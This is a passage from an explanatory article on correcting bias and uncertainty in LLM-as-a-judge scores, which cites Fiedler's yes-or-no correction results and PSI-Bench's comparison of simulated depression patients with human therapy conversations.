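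Neither correction fixes the score of an individual dialogue. A judge that scores 1.2 points too high on average may be 3 points too high on one dialogue and correct on the next. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies a method called conformal prediction to individual scores, including G-Eval's on SummEval. The method uses texts with human ratings to find how far off the judge tends to be, then gives each new text a range that should contain the human rating a chosen share of the time. The paper suggests using the middle of the range as the score.

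### When the judge's error differs between systems

Subtracting the same 1.2 points from every system leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it can't correct for a judge being more lenient with some systems than with others, as GPT-5 seems to have been in the DEPROFILE study. For event richness, a correction estimated on Eeyore alone would put the basic patient at 3.9 and Eeyore at 3.1, but the experts gave the basic patient 2.55.

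With yes-or-no verdicts, a shared correction can make the comparison worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
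|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity measured for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Gap added for each model, with weighting | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave the wrong winner, and the result appeared highly certain. It also gave the wrong sign for a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, at −21.8 points.

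Much of this is explained by the denominator of the yes-or-no formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which Fiedler calls J. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad has a J of 0, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it did little better than guessing. Adding a separate gap for each model at least got the direction right, but the estimate was about three times too large.

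Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and checking whether it differs between them before relying on a shared correction. Passing this check does not guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and their J values did not clearly differ, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

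For simulated patients, this means having clinicians rate some dialogues from every system, which multiplies the cost. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to reduce the cost when people compare pairs of systems. The team can collect more human votes on some pairs than on others, and the method accounts for the uneven sampling. It gives the judge's predictions little weight on pairs where they don't reduce the uncertainty.

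Fiedler wants researchers who report corrected scores to name the correction, give the size of the labelled sample, and say whether it was shared between systems. They should also report sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and state which sources of randomness each interval covers. If J is low or differs a lot between systems, he advises making a weaker claim rather than trying different methods to find the most favourable result.

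### Comparing simulated patients with people directly

Another option is to measure how simulated patients talk instead of asking a judge for a quality score. PSI-Bench, by Hoang and colleagues, does this for simulated patients with depression and compares the measurements with those from conversations between people. Part of the motivation was the Patient-Ψ study, in which the judges preferred the patient that experts found less realistic.

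The human conversations come from the data behind Eeyore, which pairs each conversation with a profile of the patient. Hoang and colleagues gave those profiles to simulated patients, had each one talk to a model playing the therapist for up to 16 turns, and compared the two sets of conversations on five dimensions:

| Dimension | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative and emotional progress | Over 40% still stuck on the problem at every turn | Most begin to reflect or change by about turn 3 |
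| Emotional tone | 30–50% neutral at any turn | Negative at first, increasingly positive by turn 4 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Lower, and very different from person to person | Higher, and much the same for every patient |
| Length | 9 words per sentence | 15 to 28 words per sentence |
| Words linked to depression, and hesitations | In fewer messages, but densely | In more messages, but thinly spread |

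These figures are more useful to a developer than a realism score of 3.5 because they show what to fix. They also cover the whole set of patients, so they can reveal that the patients are too similar.

Hoang and colleagues converted each of the five dimensions to a similarity score out of 100 and averaged the scores. They tested seven language models with two simulators, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. The best combination, Patient-Ψ on the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 61.8, and the worst, Roleplay-doh on GPT-OSS-120B, scored 33.3. Patient-Ψ beat Roleplay-doh on six of the seven models and nearly tied on the other. Larger models weren't reliably better, perhaps because they write more coherent and self-aware answers than a depressed person would.

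To validate the ranking, 20 mental health professionals in four groups read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one that sounded more like a real patient. The majority in each group picked the higher-ranked simulator in 91.7% of pairs (κ = 0.82). This is much better than the result for the Patient-Ψ judges, but the test was fairly easy. The pairs came from only 12 profiles, and the two simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in a ranking of 14. Agreement between individual professionals was only moderate (κ = 0.43). Neighbouring simulators typically differ by 1.6 points, and changing the model that plays the therapist can move them by up to two places, so Hoang and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from small differences in rank.

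The human conversations are also a compromise because the "patients" were actors or crowdworkers, so a simulator could score well by talking like an actor. PSI-Bench still partly relies on LLM judgments, using GPT-OSS-120B to label every message for progress and emotional tone. Those are narrower decisions than a realism score, and the labels matched the professionals' majority fairly well (κ of 0.70 and 0.73).

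The vocabulary similarity score also depends on which simulators are compared. The simulator furthest from the human conversations gets 0, so adding a worse one would raise all the other scores.

None of PSI-Bench's five dimensions measures whether the patient's statements match the profile. A simulated patient could answer in short, hesitant, repetitive sentences, match the human figures closely, and still deny the insomnia in its profile. A team using PSI-Bench would need to check the facts separately, probably with an LLM judge validated against clinicians.
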